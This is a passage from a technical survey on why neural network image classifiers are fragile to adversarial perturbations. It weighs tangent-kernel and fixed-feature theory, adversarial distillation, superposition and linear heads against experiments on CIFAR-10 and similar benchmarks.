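A robust network gives each cluster its own neuron, ReLU(μ_j·x − 5,000). At a positive centre, only that cluster's neuron is on. The attacker must turn it off and turn on a neuron from the other class, which takes a step of length 71, half the distance between two centres. Both networks classify clean inputs almost perfectly, but in general the averaging network fails at a distance of order √(d/k), while the robust one withstands perturbations of order √d.

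With binary labels, the loss does not favor neurons that distinguish clusters of the same class. A neuron with a positive output weight lowers the loss by responding to any positive cluster, so training pushes it towards every positive cluster it already responds to. Dense mixtures arise in a similar way, but a mixture is a small addition to an otherwise useful feature, while here the average of the clusters makes up the whole neuron.

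Li and colleagues prove that finer labels can make the network more robust. If it learns to predict which cluster an input belongs to, its neurons separate the clusters, and merging its predictions into the original two classes gives a classifier with robustness of order √d, without adversarial training. They also report that finer labels improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

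The theorem assumes that the clusters are known and their centres are perpendicular. Li and colleagues also argue that averaging is one of the main causes of fragility in deep networks, where they conjecture that it takes more complicated forms. Their proof covers only two-layer networks, so this broader claim rests on experiments and analogy. Fragility also depends on the data. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that for some simple Gaussian mixtures, ordinary gradient descent finds the most robust classifier. Similarly, full training need not add fragility in Dohmatob and Bietti's quadratic problem, because a wide enough network learns the target and its gradient.

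### Robust overfitting when features move

Li and Li (2025) applied feature-learning theory to adversarial training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) extends this approach to adversarial distillation, in which a student network trains on perturbed inputs to match the class probabilities of a robust teacher. A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student.

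Lee and Chung trace this to images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. For each of several architectures, they robustly trained 60 networks (six training methods with ten random seeds each) and looked for CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified. Out of 50,000 images, there were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. Since larger networks could learn most of these images, wrong labels are unlikely to be the main explanation.

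In their mathematical model, the student is a two-layer network with a cubic activation. Each input consists of several patches, one containing a signal and the rest containing Gaussian noise. In most examples, the signal lies along a direction u that the student can learn. In a few, it lies along another direction, v, which the student by construction cannot detect. The training attack perturbs only the signal patch, as in Li and Li.

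Adversarial training then proceeds as follows:

- The student learns u. The examples that contain u now have small losses and contribute little to the gradient.
- The examples that contain v still have large losses, because the student cannot use their signal. Their gradients push the weights towards the noise in their other patches.
- The student memorizes the noise of at least one of these examples. At test time, an attacker can exploit this memorized direction to overpower the signal along u.

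Without any examples of v, the robust test error on inputs that contain u goes to zero. With between a constant number and about log d examples of v, the error stays at one half or more, although the student has learned the robust feature in both cases.

A teacher can prevent or cause this failure. If t is the teacher's output and f the student's, and σ is the sigmoid function, the derivative of the distillation loss with respect to f is

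σ(f) − σ(t)

On a positive example of v where the student's output is still 0, a confident teacher has σ(t) close to 1. The derivative is then about −0.5, the same as with an ordinary label, and the student goes on to memorize noise. An uncertain teacher has t = 0 on the same example, so the derivative is zero and the example contributes nothing to the gradient. The proof for the uncertain teacher covers a limited training time, but that time is longer than the confident teacher's student needs to memorize the noise.

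In Fu and Wang's tangent model, robust overfitting occurs because adversarial training approaches the ordinary exact fit. In Lee and Chung's model, it occurs because of a mismatch between the features the labels require and those the student can represent, and removing a few examples eliminates the problem.

Their experiments support the mechanism. When they replaced up to 20% of a CIFAR-10 training set's learnable images with unlearnable ones, robust overfitting grew worse under PGD training and with a confident teacher, but not with an uncertain one. They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods:

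| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks) | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Loss of robust accuracy after its peak, under PGD | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |

The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, so the table alone is not enough to attribute the gap to confidence. Across a larger collection of public models, the student's robustness correlated strongly with the teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images, but negatively with the teacher's own robustness.

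The theorem's conditions are far from those of these experiments. It requires an input dimension of roughly N² or more for N training examples, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 images, while CIFAR-10 has an input dimension of 3,072. The theorem also assumes that the student cannot represent v. In a real network, training determines which features the network can represent, and the theorem does not explain why the network still cannot represent some robust features after training.

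## How far the results carry over to trained deep networks

An argument from fixed-feature theory to deep networks needs three premises:

- The trained network makes nearly the same predictions as some fixed-feature model.
- The two also agree on the perturbed inputs that an attacker can reach.
- Whatever makes the fixed-feature model fragile also makes the network fragile.

Theoretical work often leaves open whether its premises hold. The survey *Deep learning* (2021), for example, reviews how linearized networks generalize but does not cover when the linearization is accurate. Experiments are therefore needed to test the premises.

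### Networks compared with their linearizations

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for up to 200 epochs. At various points they replaced the network with its linearization at the current weights and continued training. Models linearized after three or four epochs had at most a third of the error of models linearized at the random starting weights, and those linearized after 30 to 90 epochs matched the fully trained network. The comparison slightly favours the linearized models, because Fort and colleagues stopped training them where test error was lowest.

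Large learning rates do not fully explain the early gap. When Fort and colleagues continued training the full network at a very low learning rate, it still beat the linearized one if they switched to that rate in the first few epochs, but not if they switched later. A fixed-feature model can describe much of training, but its features come from a network that has already learned from the labels, so theorems about the features of a randomly initialized network do not cover it.

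Trained networks are sometimes less accurate than their linearizations at initialization. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) labelled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of an eigenfunction of the neural tangent kernel at initialization. Networks and linearizations both did worse on eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues, but the linearizations were more accurate than the networks. On another set of tasks, also ordered by how well they suit the kernel, convolutional networks were more accurate than their linearizations. The kernel at initialization can therefore rank tasks by difficulty without predicting how accurate a network will be.

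Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trace these differences to the way the kernel turns towards the training labels. They measure its alignment with a labelling y(x) by

α_t = ‖E[y(x)∇_w f(x, w_t)]‖²

During training, α_t grew much more for the labelling the network was learning than for others. This helps the network fit its training data quickly, but it can make the network less accurate on new data. For one hard eigenfunction, a linearization at a ResNet-18's final weights fitted the training labels faster than one at the starting weights but had much lower test accuracy.

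How much a network outperforms its tangent kernel depends strongly on the task. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared the two at different training set sizes. On synthetic "staircase" functions, which build complicated terms out of simpler ones, the network's error was orders of magnitude smaller than the kernel's beyond about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet and its kernel performed similarly up to about 10,000 examples, a fifth of the full training set.

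*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) gives an extreme case of a trained network outperforming the tangent kernel. Each input has 30 coordinates, each equal to ±1, and the label is the product of four of them. With 10,000 examples, a network trained by stochastic gradient descent reached an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, while the tangent kernel's error stayed near 1, no better than always predicting zero.

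The kernel performs poorly because it treats all the coordinates alike and therefore weights the 27,405 possible products of four equally. A kernel predictor fitted to 10,000 examples is a combination of 10,000 functions, which can capture at most 10,000/27,405, or 36%, of a product's variance, averaged over all the possible products. The same paper found no exponential gap on smooth targets, where the kernel was somewhat more accurate with large samples.

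How far the kernel moves during training is a poor guide to these differences. Göring and colleagues found that a convolutional network's kernel moved about as much on shuffled CIFAR-10 labels as on the true ones. On staircase functions, multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference in kernel movement between true and shuffled labels but had little effect on generalization error. Kernel movement therefore shows that the theorems' assumption of a fixed kernel fails, but it doesn't show that the network has learned better features.

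*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features evolve even in lazy networks, but it uses a different definition of "feature". This does not affect the robustness theorems, because they rely on the kernel staying fixed.

### Matching predictions without matching gradients

These comparisons measure error on clean inputs, so they say little about attacks. Suppose a corner pixel x₂ is 0 in every image of a dataset, and compare two scores:

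f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ + 10x₂

f and g agree exactly on every image, but their gradients have lengths 1 and 10.05. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can move f by 0.1 and g by about 1, which is enough to change g's classification of an image with a margin of 0.5, but not f's.

Two functions can have different gradients and still be almost equally vulnerable to attack. Adding 0.01·sin(1,000x₁) to f changes its slope by up to 10 but its output by at most 0.01. The relevant condition is that the functions' outputs stay close throughout the set of allowed perturbations. If they differ by at most τ everywhere in that set, the largest changes an attacker can cause in them differ by at most 2τ.

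A network and its linearization can have similar outputs at typical inputs even when their gradients differ much more. Suppose the difference between the two is a linear function c·x, and the inputs are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. The outputs then typically differ by about ‖c‖/√d, while the gradients differ by ‖c‖. At d = 784, a typical output difference of 0.01 corresponds to a gradient difference of about 0.28. A theorem that bounds the approximation error with high probability at each fixed input also does not cover an attacker who chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights.

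Tsilivis and Kempe tested the gradients directly and found close agreement, but only for wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime. They call for a detailed study across architectures and datasets. Loo and colleagues could not transfer attacks from the starting kernel to trained ResNets, which suggests that the agreement does not extend to those networks.

Linearizing a network later in training may not solve the problem. Loo and colleagues froze the tangent features of an ordinarily trained network and fitted a new readout to them, and the resulting model looked far more robust than the network itself. Unless their attack was too weak, two models that share a tangent kernel can differ greatly in robustness. Fort and colleagues found that late linearizations match a network's accuracy, but this does not show that they match its robustness.

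### Do the same causes operate?

Even if a model and a network are equally fragile, the reasons may differ. One way to check is to compare what the theory predicts with what happens in trained networks:

| Factor | Result for fixed features or starting weights | Evidence from trained deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | gradients of a random network grow like √d | same growth after ordinary training, but adversarial training can remove it |
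| Network size | smooth memorization needs many parameters, but extra random features may not help | larger networks can robustly learn more training images |
| Activation | removing the linear component lowers sensitivity | Bombari and colleagues tested this only in fixed-feature models |
| Starting scale | a large starting function keeps lazy networks fragile | a change of scale also changes how much the features move |

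The theory matches trained networks most closely on the effect of input dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the adversarial vulnerability of convolutional networks trained on enlarged images grew as √d, as predicted. This result does not establish the cause, because initial weights that training never removes would produce the same growth, but so could weights that training adds in directions where the images hardly vary. Adversarial training can eliminate the growth, so the architecture does not make it inevitable.

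In Lee and Chung's experiments, larger networks robustly learned most of the training images that smaller ones could not, which fits the idea that robust fitting needs capacity. But the architectures differ in more than size, so this is only rough support for theorems about parameter counts.

Tsilivis and Kempe tested the role of the starting function directly in their comparison of wide networks with the kernel, by subtracting it from the trained network and attacking what was left. The attacks still reduced accuracy to 0%, so the starting function was not necessary for fragility in those networks, although it can make a network more fragile.

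Wang and colleagues' theorem depends on a large starting function, and Zhang and colleagues proved that lazy networks with a small one can fit their training data robustly. Lee and Chung therefore interpret the theorem too broadly when they take it as a sign that robustness may be incompatible with lazy training in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* draws the safer conclusion that tangent-kernel theory does not fully explain robustness in practical networks.

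### Is fragility unavoidable?

One robust network is enough to refute a claim that all networks are fragile to perturbations of a given size. In Singh and colleagues' tests with ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5, adversarial training raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 54.6%.

If an image has a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, a perturbation of this length is 1/√d of the image's length, or 1.8% for d = 3,072. The theorems show that random and lazily trained networks fail at perturbations of this order. The result does not contradict the theorems, because they do not specify the constant, but it shows that trained deep networks can be less fragile at this scale than an ordinary ResNet.

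In Lee and Chung's 2026 comparison, student networks trained with the uncertain teacher averaged 50.6% accuracy against AutoAttack's ℓ∞ attacks and 85.1% on clean images. These figures are averages over five training methods, so they are a lower bound on the accuracy that networks can reach. Benchmarks such as RobustBench rank networks by similar measurements. A higher score raises the lower bound, but a score below 100% doesn't prove that the remaining errors are unavoidable.

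The results do not rule out a trade-off either. In the two-class model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 85.1% standard accuracy can have 50.6% robust accuracy if the strong feature is right at least 77% of the time. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so this calculation is only an illustration. Much of the shortfall may instead come from poor generalization, as Yang and colleagues argue.

### Superposition

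Superposition offers a different explanation for large gradients. Suppose a layer with m dimensions represents M features, with M greater than m. Its activation vector is Σ_i a_i v_i, where a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is a vector of length 1. Reading out feature j gives

v_j·Σ_i a_i v_i = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i(v_j·v_i)

The sum on the right is interference, which is usually small on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active and their contributions partly cancel. An attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the signs so that the contributions add up.

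If the v_i are random, the gradient of the readout with respect to the feature strengths has length about √(1 + M/m). With M = 10,000 and m = 500, this is 4.6, compared with 1 if every feature had its own dimension. Suppose 20 features are active, each with strength 1. Interference then typically changes the readout by about 0.2. Changing the feature strengths along this gradient by 5% of the length of the original strength vector moves the readout by 1.0, as much as turning feature j fully on.

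This part of the explanation is linear, and the calculation is the same as for a linear classifier under an ℓ2 attack. Fixed-feature theory does not explain why training packs the features together, or how nonlinear layers filter out interference on clean inputs.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small models that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 models, varying the share of active features from 100% to 10%. Such models use more superposition when fewer features are active at once. When the models were attacked with perturbations 10% as long as the average input, vulnerability rose with the number of features per hidden unit, except for a dip where features form opposite pairs. With another attack, designed for these models, the correlation was about 0.99.

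Gorton and Lewis also tested whether making a model more robust changes its superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per hidden unit, and in the pair of models they examined most closely, average interference in the robust model was half that in the ordinary one. However, the robust models were often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features matters too. The first experiment changed superposition only indirectly, by varying how many features were active, which also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller.

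In real networks, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition" could test only whether robustness affects superposition. The experiments used ResNet-18 networks with different degrees of adversarial training and sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few learned directions. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks. The paper interprets this as less superposition and says its authors know of no other explanation, but activations concentrated in a few directions would also be easier to reconstruct. Multi-step attacks raised the number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351. This would be expected if the attacks exploited interference between features, but unusual inputs might also activate more features for other reasons.

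Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition more directly. Their inputs contain evidence for k classes, and the label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this information through m hidden units. The strongest ℓ2 attack from class j to class c has direction

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_c − w_j)

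where W_e is the matrix that maps inputs to hidden units and w_c and w_j are the readout vectors of the two classes. PGD attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. That alone is weak evidence for superposition, since the formula holds for any linear network. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 is more informative:

| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
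|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that cannot explain the whole decline, because robust accuracy was higher with ten classes and five hidden units (87.2%) than with eight classes and two hidden units (11.1%). When the network had one hidden unit per class, none of 1,000 attacks changed a prediction without also changing the true label. Such a network can compute the evidence for every class exactly, so there are no errors for an attack to exploit.

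Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between models. If two networks arrange their features the same way up to a rotation, the formula gives both the same attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the input features were correlated, which determines how similar the learned arrangements are. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the features were uncorrelated and 98% of the time when they were most strongly correlated.

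To test image classifiers, they put a narrow layer before the output layer of vision transformers. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The last column is the correlation between how much an attack changes the scores of uninvolved classes and how much it should change them given the overlaps between the readout vectors:

| Units in the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation |
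|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The correlations support the claim that attacks exploit interference, but some of the trend would appear even if they didn't, because a narrower layer leaves an attack less room to deviate from the predicted direction. Random movements that favour the target class over the original one have an average cosine of 0.64 with that direction when the layer has two dimensions, but only 0.26 when it has ten.

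Widening the layer reduced the average overlap between the readout vectors from 0.61 to 0.12 but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points. The share of correctly classified images that survived the attack fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude from the accuracies that low capacity does not explain the vulnerability. These results are also evidence that superposition in the output layer is not the main cause, though superposition in earlier layers could be.

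Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimension of the representation from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlation measures the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

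### Linear heads on frozen networks

Fixed features are sometimes the real system and not an approximation. Practitioners often take a pretrained network, freeze it, and fit only a linear classifier, or head, to its outputs:

f(x) = w·φ(x)

When a linear head w is trained on a frozen pretrained feature map φ, the network's random starting weights matter only through φ. The theory of linear readouts applies to w, with φ(x) as the input. To first order, an attacker with budget ε can change the score wᵀφ(x) by up to ε‖J(x)ᵀw‖_q, where J(x) is the Jacobian of φ and ℓq is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. A robust head therefore needs features that predict the label and change slowly with the input.

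Ordinary regularization may not find such a head. Suppose two features both equal the label on clean inputs, but their input gradients are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 20. Among heads with a margin of 1, (½, ½) has the smallest weights. Its input gradient has length about 10, so an ℓ2 perturbation of about 0.1 reaches the boundary. The head (1, 0) has larger weights, but reaching its boundary takes a perturbation of length 1. Weight decay leads to the fragile head because it penalizes the size of w, not the size of the input gradient Jᵀw. Training the head on attacked images would favour the robust one. If every predictive feature had a gradient of length 20, no choice of head would help much.

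Singh and colleagues' defence, which changes only the final layer, raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under ℓ∞ attack by at most 3.4 points, whereas replacing the ordinary network with an adversarially trained one raised it by 41. The feature map therefore mattered far more than this change to the final layer. However, the defence selects directions by their correlation with the label on clean inputs, so the result does not show how well the best possible final layer would do.

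Stevinson and colleagues also attacked a pretrained CLIP model, which classifies an image by comparing its representation with those of the class names. Apart from rescaling, this comparison is a linear head on a frozen network. They collected 10,000 images on which an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 succeeded. The model still classified 98% of these images correctly when random noise was added instead. Linear classifiers show the same contrast between chosen and random perturbations. Because the researchers kept only successful attacks, the experiment does not measure the model's overall robust accuracy.

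A robust feature map does not guarantee a robust network if training can change more than the linear head. A linear head can only reweight the features it receives, but the later layers that Allen-Zhu and Li retrained on clean images could learn new fragile features from robust ones.
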